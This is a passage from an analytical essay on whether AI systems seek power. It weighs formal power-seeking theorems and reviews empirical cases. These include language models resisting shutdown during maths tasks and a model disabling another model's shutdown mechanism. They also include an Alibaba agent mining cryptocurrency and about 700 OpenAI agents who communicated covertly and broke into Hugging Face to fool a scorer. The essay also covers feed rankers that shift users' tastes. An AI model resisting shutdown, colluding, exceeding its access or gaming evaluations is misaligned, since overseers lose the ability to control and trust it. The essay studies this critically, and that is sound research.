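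Krakovna and Kramar's result also requires more of the agent than the earlier theorems did, because the agent has to act optimally for its goal in situations it has never encountered. A lookup table filled in during training has no useful entries for those situations, so the agent must have some general way of working out where its actions lead, even if it has no model of the people who might switch it off. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the related criticism that the result moves the idealisation from optimality to compatibility with training without removing it. It treats it as an open empirical question whether advanced systems represent shutdown as a cost.

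### How much the theorems predict

Even if the theorems do apply to some trained system, and it tends to keep its options open, it may not pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Arguments for catastrophe need agents to go that far, and Thorstad points out that this doesn't follow from their tending to pursue power. He treats this as a separate gap from the one between power being useful and agents pursuing it. Most people want to be paid for their work, but very few want to rule the world, and that isn't only because they expect to fail. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to this point, and note that a state can seek power without obliterating all its competitors, perhaps because it also gives some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

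Thorstad adds that resistance to shutdown belongs to a later stage of the argument. It helps explain why people might fail to stop a system that was already trying to take over, but not why the system would try.

He also objects to how the theorems count states. His example replaces the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave, where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem on optimal policies implies that agents will tend to go there, which would be an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless. Someone could reply that a sophisticated agent would see all those states as much the same, but then they can't rely on the count to show that agents avoid an ordinary off switch.

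The best response is to count two outcomes as different only if training can reward one over the other. This happens in Montezuma's Revenge when the reward depends on items rather than whole screens. If training never rewards one kind of sheep-counting over another, all of Dreamland counts as a single outcome. This answers the objection but makes the theorem much less general, because applying it requires knowing a lot about the training. The resulting tendency may also be slight, as the sword and key example shows.

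Another objection is that the number of rearrangements under which an agent resists shutdown may be weak evidence of how likely training is to produce such an agent. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her, which he values at 1 and −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options would create many more rearrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one.

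A defender can reply that the theorems are meant for people who don't know an agent's goals, and that treating all goals as equally likely is reasonable when one knows nothing about them. But developers usually know something about what they trained a system to do. Treating all goals as equally likely is most useful for systems whose training is unlike anything people have studied, and it should count for less as evidence about a particular system comes in.

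In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts the even count for the sake of argument and finds that it yields less than people expect. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. She may care about anything, including how she reaches an outcome. He proves that in any one-off choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one would make her enormously rich and the other would do nothing.

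When Sia has three or more acts to choose from, she is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. Gallow illustrates this with three acts that she has about a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of choosing. The same probabilities would result if the first act had one certain result, the second had two equally likely results and the third had four. This bias doesn't clearly favour survival, because if Sia is a novel and disruptive agent, keeping her alive may leave more to chance than ending her life would.

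Gallow finds two more biases, one towards preserving an agent's current desires and one towards acts that give it more choices later. The second agrees with Turner's results, since two of the three complete plans in the candy game begin with waiting. But Gallow and Turner disagree about what this bias means, because Gallow doesn't think that having more choices later is the same as surviving, gaining resources or having power in any ordinary sense, though they may overlap in particular decisions. He concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the idea that catastrophe is the default outcome.

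One weakness of his approach is that Sia's attitude to one possible world is independent of her attitude to another, even if the two differ only trivially. Most goals aren't like that. An agent that wants more paperclips will like nearly all worlds with more paperclips, and money or computing power would help it reach many of them. Modelling desires as random may therefore understate how useful resources are to agents with recognisable goals, but correcting for this requires assuming something about those goals.

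Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* compares positions an agent could be in. Each position lets the agent bring about some set of probability distributions over final outcomes. If position X allows every distribution that position Y allows and more, an agent with random goals is strictly more likely to choose X. If X extends the range of Y in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose X, and will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

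Gallow regards results like this as too easy. A power that has no downside is useful by definition, but so is a supply of birthday candles that has no downside, and nobody expects superintelligent machines to collect those. Tarsney replies that an elementary result can still have consequences. An agent that survives can usually choose to do nothing, so it has at least the options it would have if it were dead. The result therefore covers survival, and something similar holds for free information. The willingness to take risks is also a real prediction about behaviour.

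Most choices, however, open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no general ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose in every case. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Position X lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Position Y lets the agent raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome prefers X, where it is certain to succeed, to Y, where its chance is 5/6. An agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers Y, where its chance is 1/2, to X, where its chance is 1/3. Neither position is simply more powerful, and we can't predict which one an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals.

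The theory makes firmer predictions when more power is within reach. Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any other position for every agent that maximises expected utility, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that such agents will be strongly tempted if they have a good chance of getting it, unless seeking it would require a large sacrifice or they already expect to do very well without it. In a world like the present one, where no individual can hope for anything close to absolute power, the theory may predict little. He adds that, for someone worried about catastrophe, even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough cause for concern.

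This doesn't help the case for unaware power-seeking very much. A system can learn to return to a charger because it gets thousands of chances, but it can't learn from thousands of successful takeovers. To act on a rare chance to gain near-absolute power, it would ordinarily have to recognise the chance and predict what would follow, which comes close to Carlsmith's definition of strategic awareness. It wouldn't need this foresight if it could gain that power through small steps, each similar enough to something that training had already rewarded. The theorems don't rule out such a path, but they don't show that it's likely either.

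Turner's doubts about what reward does in training apply to all of these results, and a footnote in the 2022 paper already raises them. *The Veto Variable* applies the same caution to Krakovna and Kramar's theorem. When Turner later shared the 2022 result online, he still thought it was informative about decision-makers that care about outcomes, but he considered the usual worries about "utility maximization" subtly misguided. This criticism applies less to Theorem 3.6 than to the theorem on optimal policies, because Theorem 3.6 doesn't require a policy to optimise its reward. It requires only that rearranging the rewards would reliably redirect what training produces. Researchers could test that directly by training the same system many times with different rewards.

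### A checklist for the next theorem

Suppose someone proves that 95% of goals would make an agent that runs a warehouse avoid being switched off. Four questions help decide how much this matters.

1. **What does the result average over?** The 95% might come from a model with 20 states where the agent could remain forever, only one of which is off. The off state has the highest reward in one arrangement out of 20. This is a fact about arrangements of rewards, and the proportion of real warehouse agents that resist shutdown could be far higher or lower.
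2. **Who chose the measure?** If the same model treated "off" as 20 separate states, one for each place the robot might stop, only 19 of the 39 lasting states would involve staying on, and the 95% would become about 49%.
3. **What does it assume about training?** The proof might treat the agent's goals in new situations as random, even though its operators switched it off every night during training. It might also assume that the agent acts well in places it has never seen, in which case it doesn't apply to a system that only repeats learned habits.
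4. **How much power does it imply?** An agent that avoids the off state keeps running. It needn't acquire more computers, mislead its operators or have any response when someone cuts the electricity.

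## Judging trained agents that gather resources or avoid shutdown

The warehouse agent is imaginary, but researchers have watched real agents hoard objects, get around a shutdown and break into another company's computers. Their behavior is known, but it is hard to work out what caused it.

### How reward teaches an agent to take things

In a hypothetical example, a simulated mouse passes a key in a maze and at first picks it up half the time. In 40% of the runs where it takes the key, it goes on to open a chest and earns a reward of 1. Without the key, it never earns anything.

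A basic form of reinforcement learning stores a number θ for picking up the key, and the mouse picks it up with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). After a run in which the mouse took the key, the rule adds α × reward × (1 − p) to θ, where α is a small number that sets the size of the steps. After a run in which it left the key, the rule subtracts α × reward × p. On average, each run changes θ by

α × 0.4 × p × (1 − p).

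This is always positive, so the mouse takes the key more and more often. With α = 0.1, it takes the key about 73% of the time after roughly 110 runs and 95% after roughly 620.

The training rule uses only what the mouse did and what it scored, not the fact that keys open chests. A lucky run also makes irrelevant actions more likely, such as a left turn on the way to the chest, but over many runs these changes average out to zero. The mouse's tendency to take keys keeps growing because taking them raises its score.

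The hide-and-seek agents that Carlsmith mentions learned by a more elaborate version of this process. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Agents could move an object or lock it in place, and only the team that locked it could unlock it. A game lasted 240 steps. For the first 40% of them, the seekers couldn't move and no agent earned points. After that, each hider gained 1 point per step if all the hiders were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers got the opposite. Agents earned no points for touching a box or a ramp.

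After about 25 million games, the hiders were pushing boxes together and locking them to make shelters. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in. Within 10 million more, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before the seekers could move. Baker and colleagues expected no further strategies, but after 380 million games in all, the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking every box first.

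The hiders did gain power, at least until the game ended, because a team that has locked all the ramps and boxes can do things its opponents can't. The behaviour came from the opponents as well as from reward, since each new tactic changed what earned the other team reward. Variety in the arenas also mattered, as fewer of these stages appeared when the researchers made the arenas more alike.

It is harder to say whether the hiders planned any of this. Baker and colleagues write that the hiders "intentionally" change their environment, but they didn't test for intention. During training, a second network, the *critic*, estimated how much reward would follow from each situation. This estimate is a single number, not a forecast of what seekers will do without ramps. The network that chose the actions might still have learned to make such forecasts.

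Baker and colleagues also gave the trained agents new tasks, such as navigation and construction. On several tasks, they learned faster or ended up better than agents without hide-and-seek experience, but the differences were modest. If the hide-and-seek agents had acquired a general understanding of what boxes and ramps make possible, more of it would probably have carried over. In any case, they observed only the objects, the other agents and the time left to prepare, so they had no information about the people running the experiment or the computer the agents ran on.

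### Making the resource useless

To tell whether an agent gathers a resource out of habit or as part of a plan, researchers can make the resource useless and see whether the agent still gathers it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran this kind of test in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where opening a chest used up a key and only opening chests earned reward. They then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

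The agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and collecting them delayed its reward. It sometimes went to the corner of the screen, where the game displays the keys the player is already carrying, and spent the rest of the game trying to collect those.

The useless keys alone don't prove that the agent had no plan, because it might have planned badly, for example by expecting more chests to appear. Its attempts to collect the display are stronger evidence, since they suggest that it had learned to move towards anything that looked like a key.

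*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a game in which an agent collects keys to open chests. In mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that valued keys for their own sake would still open chests, so its behaviour would be close to ideal. In mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests, it would take long detours to collect keys it didn't need. Training only on the first kind of maze therefore gives an agent little reason to value opening chests over collecting keys. Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent may learn to pursue keys because it comes across them more often than it opens chests.

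Like the robot vacuum cleaner's habit, an agent's gathering of resources that keep it alive can depend on the length of its training runs. Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), describe agents that collect apples and can pick up shields against monsters. A monster that hits a shielded agent dies and destroys the shield, so shields become useless once the monsters are gone. An agent trained on 25-step games collected more shields and fewer apples than one trained on 200-step games. An agent trained on 100-step games, which were long enough for it to experience life without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the 200-step one.

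Another test is to move the agent to a setting where two explanations predict different behaviour. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It could have learned either to head for the wall there or to go right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there.

The critic trained alongside that agent gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. If the agent had been following those values, it would have stopped there or turned back. So finding a representation in a trained system doesn't show that the representation guides the system's behavior.

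Langosco and colleagues also tried a formal measure of whether a goal or a fixed rule better explains an agent's path. In a small grid world, it gave a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed to an agent that always went to where the goal used to be, and 7% to an agent that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. But a lookup table that sends a robot back to its charger from every room would also score as goal-directed, because the measure detects consistent pursuit of something, whether or not the system can predict what getting it would lead to.

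### Planning without a built-in model

Researchers sometimes have to look inside an agent to find out whether it plans. Thomas Bush and colleagues did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), using an agent trained with a model-free method to play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable.

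Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the agent's internal activity and found that this activity encoded which way the agent would later push the boxes. When the researchers altered the encoded plan, the agent's behaviour changed to match, so the plan was guiding its actions. The agent also solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before moving.

This is direct evidence for what *Misalignment or misuse?* argued could happen. Like the Sokoban agent, the hide-and-seek agents were trained with model-free methods, so they may also have planned where to put their ramps. But the Sokoban agent's plans, like AlphaGo's, covered only the game.

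### Models that know what a shutdown is

Language models can explain what a shutdown does, so when one resists shutdown, the question is whether that knowledge caused the resistance. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, ran the best-known tests. Thorstad describes the most comprehensive version, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of maths problems, requesting each new one with a command. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer further questions. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

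When the prompt told the models to comply with a shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that they should comply even if it interfered with the task left Grok 4 at 67%. Telling it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction brought it down to 2%. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, however, reports that stricter prompts raised Grok 4's resistance from 93% to 97%. The two accounts may describe different versions of the prompts. Live Science also reports that Palisade's researchers suggested a drive to survive and unclear instructions as possible reasons for the resistance, but thought these couldn't be the whole explanation.

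Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes a closer look at a similar set-up. The researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of five conditions:

| What the model was facing | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown during the task, with no advance instructions | 7% |
| A warning that shutdown might come and that it must comply | 84% |
| The same, with shutdown taking priority over everything else | 100% |
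| The same, and a newer model would replace it after a wipe | 100% |
| Shutdown only after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

The researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to save work or submit answers early, so the 7% compliance rate doesn't mean that the model sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. With the warning, the failures ranged from looking around the file system to trying to interfere with the shutdown script. When the researchers tested o3 and o4-mini in the last three conditions, 500 times each, both always complied.

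In the last row of the table, the answers are already in, so staying on no longer helps with the task, and the resistance disappears. A general habit of avoiding shutdown would have continued. In the row above, the threat of being wiped didn't bring the resistance back. Both results count against the idea that these models value their survival for its own sake.

Gemini's written reasoning supports the same interpretation. When it failed to comply despite the warning, its reasoning mentioned needing to finish the task or avoid losing progress. In 89% of these runs, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge, compared with 33% of the noncompliant runs without the warning.

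One commenter on the post argued that the model had still followed the logic of instrumental convergence. In the commenter's view, it had worked out that a shutdown would stop it from finishing, and it backed down only because it gave more weight to explicit instructions. One of the investigators replied that this convergence was specific to the task and gave no evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation. The commenter thought the distinction made little difference, because a system that works out in every new task that staying on is useful will behave much like one that always wants to stay on.

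Both sides accept that the models connected the shutdown with failing their tasks, so these tests are poor examples of unaware power-seeking, even if the models have no drive to survive. They are also weak examples of strategic awareness, because a model needs only to recognise a shutdown as an obstacle to get around it, without considering what lasting control over its own operation would make possible. Training that rewards finishing tasks would reinforce getting around obstacles of many kinds.

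Thorstad gives two further reasons for caution: the models' actions in these tests would have done no significant harm, and only one of the thirteen kept resisting at high rates after the instructions became clearer. He thinks this could even count as evidence against widespread resistance.

Instructions don't explain every case so easily. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which models had the chance to protect other models. Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the two had a history of positive interactions. A Google DeepMind team had found that models almost never schemed to preserve themselves unless the prompt stressed the importance of their goals, but the prompts in the Berkeley and Santa Cruz experiments contained no such language.

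Protecting another model doesn't obviously help a model finish its own work. It might reflect a learned habit of cooperation, or a judgment that the other model would be useful later. The researchers could test the second explanation by making it clear to the model that the two would never work together again.

### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

The evidence from one case at Alibaba is too thin to show what the system was doing. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how researchers there trained a model called ROME to write code and use software tools. A firewall reported suspicious traffic from the training servers, some of it typical of cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a break-in or a configuration error, but the alerts kept recurring at times when an agent was running code. The agent had also opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine.

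The researchers write that the agent was not prompted to do any of this and that its tasks didn't require it. They call the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of training the agent to use tools. The phrase could mean either that the agent mined currency because money would be useful or only that mining emerged as a by-product of the way it worked.

*The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the first view, saying the model had concluded that money would help it with its task. Commenters pointed out that the researchers report no such reasoning. One noticed that the researchers describe the incident in a section about preparing training data, so the agent may have been a different model generating examples for ROME to learn from.

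Another comment quotes a later statement, which the commenter attributes to Alibaba. According to the statement, the model's task was to investigate unusual processor use on a server, and it decided to simulate a cryptocurrency miner so that there would be a suspicious process to find. The statement also says that this happened in an isolated environment and had no effect outside it. That is hard to reconcile with the original report, which described behaviour beyond the intended sandbox and counted an outside connection among the most serious findings.

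These explanations make different predictions. If the agent wanted money, the mining should have paid into an account the agent could use, and the agent should have tried to spend the proceeds. If it was building a scene for a security exercise, the mining should appear only in that kind of task, and any account details might well be fake. If training had reinforced mining, it should have become more common as training went on, and earlier runs with mining should have scored higher than similar runs without it. The researchers could probably settle this from their logs, but they haven't published the relevant details. The only gain they clearly report is computing time, and they don't mention any money.

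### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings.

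The agents were taking a test of hacking skill and were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, obtaining login credentials and private data and gaining the ability to run their own code on its servers. This is power in the ordinary sense, and far more than a locked ramp or a few extra minutes on a maths test provides.

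The agents' motive was narrow by comparison. Many of them had tasks that were unintentionally impossible to complete in the required way. The test's designers estimated that this was true of about 30% to 40% of the tasks. The agents soon found a way to produce correct answers without doing the work, but they believed an automated scorer would check how they reached those answers. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

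OpenAI wasn't running any such check, and the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the answers they already had. They went to so much trouble because they were wrong about how they were being scored. A simple habit of collecting credentials probably wouldn't depend on a belief like that. The agents' messages also show them dividing up work, predicting what each approach could achieve, and dropping some projects for more promising ones.

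One of the main coordinating agents had others check whether Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs the agents had to attack in the test, since a connection could have let them swap in easier versions. When they found none, it seemed to abandon the attack on Hugging Face, as one would expect if access mattered only as a means to a better score. This evidence is limited, because the agent's record ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of time.

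Some behaviour is harder to explain as each agent pursuing its own score. Agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts but would give the group useful information. Many had little to lose, because they were running out of time or thought they had already spoiled their chances. But METR also found that agents were generally inclined to help each other, and one researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. Agents also joined the attack despite recognising that it was unethical and outside their task.

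So the agents planned, and they represented what greater access would allow them to do. This makes the break-in weak evidence that AI systems can seek power without a model of it, but it doesn't show that these agents would have sought power for any larger purpose. Training may also have contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, so reward could have reinforced the practice. METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

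Its conclusions deserve some caution for other reasons too. The investigators couldn't run new experiments on the internal research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, so they couldn't see how it would behave with possible tasks or different instructions. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. About 5% of the attackers were copies of that model, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents in the transcripts.

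On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the internal system that earlier agents had used to communicate, which deleted their messages. By 8 July, newly launched agents had found ways to communicate again. They had no earlier messages to learn from, so similar models in similar circumstances must have rediscovered the idea. The attack faded after a large share of the agents stopped running on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't determine. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access the next day.

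### The cases compared

| Case | What the system gained | What process produced the behaviour | What represented the consequences of power | Whether the gain lasted against opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek agents | Control of boxes and ramps until the game ended | Reward for staying hidden or finding hiders, and opponents that kept improving | Unknown, as nobody looked for internal plans; they had no information about people | Until the other team found a counter; new responses came from further training |
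| Key-hoarding agent | Keys, half of them useless | Reward for opening chests, in mazes where keys were scarce | Probably nothing, since the agent also chased pictures of keys | Nobody opposed it |
| Models in shutdown tests | Time to finish a maths task | Probably training to complete tasks, combined with unclear instructions | The models' reasoning, which linked shutdown to losing their work | Clear instructions ended nearly all of the resistance |
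| Alibaba's mining agent | Computing time; no reported money | Unclear: a plan, a by-product of training or a simulated attack | Unknown | The alerts recurred until researchers traced them to the agent |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Credentials, private data, control of servers and one another's help | Pursuit of a high score on tasks that were often impossible; the role of training is unknown | The agents' reasoning and messages, which described what access would allow | Communication resumed after OpenAI deleted the messages; Hugging Face ended the access |

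## Judging systems optimised for attention and approval

The software that orders a social media feed reaches far more people than the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but unlike them, it can't state a goal in writing. It might learn to change its users so that they are easier to please. It would then have gained influence over people, which Carlsmith counts as a form of power, even if it had no internal representation of influence.

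### How a feed ranker works

When someone opens a social media app, the platform gathers posts it could show, some from accounts the person follows and some from strangers. A trained model predicts how likely the person is to click on, like or reply to each post. The platform combines these predictions into a single score for each post, using weights its engineers chose, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top.

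For example, a click might count for 1 point and a reply for 10. A holiday photo with an 8% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.18. An angry political post with a 5% chance of a click and a 3% chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35, so it ranks higher.

The platform records what people do and regularly retrains the model on those records to keep its predictions up to date. Engineers also compare versions of the whole ranker in A/B tests. They give different versions to two random groups of users, compare figures such as clicks or time spent, and keep the version that does better.

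A feed is meant to serve people's tastes, but the posts it shows can also change them. Someone who sees a lot of football may come to enjoy it more, and will then click on more of it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for cases like this, where an algorithm changes the data it will later receive. A feed can also change who stays. If it annoys people with moderate views until they leave, the remaining users will be easier to predict, so its accuracy will rise even though nobody's taste has changed.

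### Two policies and two tests

Suppose a platform has to choose between two ranking policies, M and N. Users who get M click on a steady 10% of the posts they see. Users who get N click on 9% in the first week. But N shows a lot of celebrity gossip, and users slowly acquire a taste for it, so their click rate rises by 2% each week (9%, then 9.18%, then 9.36%).

| Week | M's click rate | N's click rate that week | N's average so far |
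|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.00% | 9.00% |
| 4 | 10% | 9.55% | 9.27% |
| 7 | 10% | 10.14% | 9.56% |
| 11 | 10% | 10.97% | 9.96% |
| 12 | 10% | 11.19% | 10.06% |

If the engineers run the test for one week, they keep M. If they run it for twelve, they keep N, whose average over the whole period is

9% × (1.02¹² − 1)/(12 × 0.02) ≈ 10.06%.

Neither policy represents changes in taste. Each could be a fixed set of weights like the ones above, and the engineers might look only at clicks. The length of the test determines the outcome, much as the length of the training runs determined whether the robot vacuum cleaner stayed near its charger.

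A platform can't avoid the problem just by running short tests, because long tests expose misleading headlines, which get clicks at first and then put people off. A short test can also favour N if its users aren't new to it. If both groups had spent six weeks with their policies, a test in week seven would favour N by 10.14% to 10%.

The rising click rate doesn't prove that tastes changed, either, because N might have been learning what its users already liked. To check, the engineers could show both groups the same fixed selection of posts before and after the twelve weeks. If N had only learned about its users, the two groups should still respond alike. If N had given its users a taste for gossip, they would click on the gossip more than M's users did.

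### Simulated users who change

Krueger and colleagues built small tests to find out when a learning system starts to exploit its influence over its own future. In one, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect, playing against its own previous choice. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating earns a full point more in the next. The training rule counts only the current round, so the agent should learn to defect, and agents trained with this rule alone did.

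The researchers then added an outer loop that worked rather like a series of A/B tests. They trained many agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although the reward was unchanged. This happened even when the copying took place after every round. The researchers suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, so it is already benefiting. N's advantage in a week-seven test has the same explanation.

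In their terms, the one-week test *hides* the incentive to change users' tastes and the twelve-week test *reveals* it. Hiding such an incentive can be hard even without an outer loop. Another experiment used only a learner that kept a running estimate of each action's value and ignored future rewards, yet in three of five runs it cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its last choice, so most of its experience of cooperating came from rounds that earlier cooperation had already improved.

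They also simulated a news site where seeing a story on a topic increased users' interest in that topic, and users who disliked what they saw tended to visit less. With the outer loop, the recommender became accurate sooner, and its users' interests moved faster and further. The extra movement appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests a system needs some skill before it can benefit from influencing users. The researchers built these effects on users into the simulation, so the result doesn't show how strongly real news changes readers.

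One way to remove the incentive is to keep moving the learners between groups of users, so that whatever one learner gains by changing its users goes to the next. This worked in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares a recommender trained to maximise engagement over a long period with one trained to maximise engagement on the next choice only. The simulated users' tastes could drift, and users with certain tastes made more predictable choices, which made them easier to engage. The long-term recommender scored 7.49 for engagement, compared with 5.71 for the short-term one, and moved users much further towards the same tastes. Measured by users' initial tastes, the items they chose were worth 1.99 under the short-term recommender and −0.08 under the long-term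 one. The short-term recommender moved tastes in the same direction, so removing the reward for long-term effects doesn't eliminate these shifts.

Carroll and colleagues also trained a recommender to avoid such shifts by penalising it for departing from users' original tastes and from the tastes users would have developed if they had seen random items. Its engagement score fell to 5.28, but the items it recommended scored 6.21 when judged by users' original tastes. They chose a setting in which a long-term recommender would benefit from changing people, and they noted that nobody had measured how much manipulation of this kind happens in practice.

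### A strategy that looks like a plan

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulates a system that makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing news source. Simulated users who see posts from the opposing side become more likely to click on posts from their own. This is a simplified version of an effect some studies have found among real social media users.

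The system learned a three-stage strategy for left-wing users. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out which way the user leaned. It then showed mainly right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked on. In the second half it switched to left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists didn't react to opposing posts in this way, and the system mostly showed them centrist posts.

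This can increase total clicks. A strongly left-wing user in the simulation starts by clicking on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones, so 30 left-wing posts would get 12 clicks on average. If seeing ten right-wing posts raised the user's click rate on left-wing posts to 75%, the highest the simulation allows, the system would get 1 click from those ten posts and 15 from the next twenty left-wing posts, or 16 in total.

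The system only recorded how many posts it had shown from each source and how many the user had clicked on, and it learned how many clicks to expect after each possible choice. Those records roughly indicated a user's leanings, but nothing in the system predicted how a post would change the user's opinions. A person who sounded someone out, provoked them and then profited from their anger would have a plan, but the system learned to provoke people because doing so led to more clicks later.

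Kasirzadeh and Evans offer a precise test of whether a system exploits its influence. It does if the same training would have taught it to recommend something different in a world where recommendations had no effect on people's preferences. The same reasoning applies to M and N. If N's users never acquired a taste for gossip, their click rate would stay at 9%, and M would win a test of any length. The platform would therefore be keeping N because it changes people. Engineers can run Kasirzadeh and Evans's test in a simulation, but they can't switch off a real feed's influence on its users.

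The benefit of this strategy may also be small. A crude alternative earned similar rewards without deliberately polarising anyone. It recommended sources at random for the first third of the session, then recommended only the one that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because the system kept learning the harmful strategy even though a harmless one did about as well. The result also means that a platform could give up the harmful strategy without losing much reward, at least in this simulation.

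### Experiments on real feeds

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to change what some Facebook users saw. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes an experiment with 23,377 users, in which the researchers cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third. Users saw more from the other side and less uncivil language, but none of eight measures of their attitudes changed detectably, including their feelings about the opposing party and their belief in false claims.

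Another of these experiments replaced the usual ranking with a feed that showed the newest posts first. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from George Washington University's IDDP, reports that users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. The researchers again found no detectable effect on political attitudes. A third experiment reduced the number of reshared posts, which didn't change attitudes either, according to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, a Niskanen Center interview with one of the researchers.

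These large experiments count against the idea that a feed has a strong, continuing influence on its users' opinions. They don't rule out an earlier effect, because removing a ranker can show only what changes afterwards, and by 2020 many participants had presumably been using ranked feeds for years.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off. In 2023 they paid 4,965 US users of X, formerly Twitter, to use either the ranked feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. About 1,200 of these users had been on the chronological feed before the experiment. Those in this group who switched to the ranked feed became more engaged, and their views on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the group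 to about the 55th percentile. For example, 25% of them thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, plausibly because of the accounts people had followed while it was on. Gauthier and colleagues found that the ranked feed showed more conservative posts and more posts by political activists, and that users who had switched to it were more likely to follow conservative activists. These users would keep seeing posts from those accounts even after returning to a chronological feed. This could explain why the experiments on Facebook and Instagram found so little.

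This result calls for caution because people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, and most participants self-reported whether they had kept to the assigned feed. The effect also didn't extend to party loyalty or hostility between the parties.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reordered the X feeds of 1,256 participants for ten days, moving posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or partisan animosity up or down. Northeastern Global News reports that, on a 100-point scale of warmth towards the opposing party, people who saw more of these posts became about 2 points cooler on average, and people who saw fewer became about 2 points warmer.

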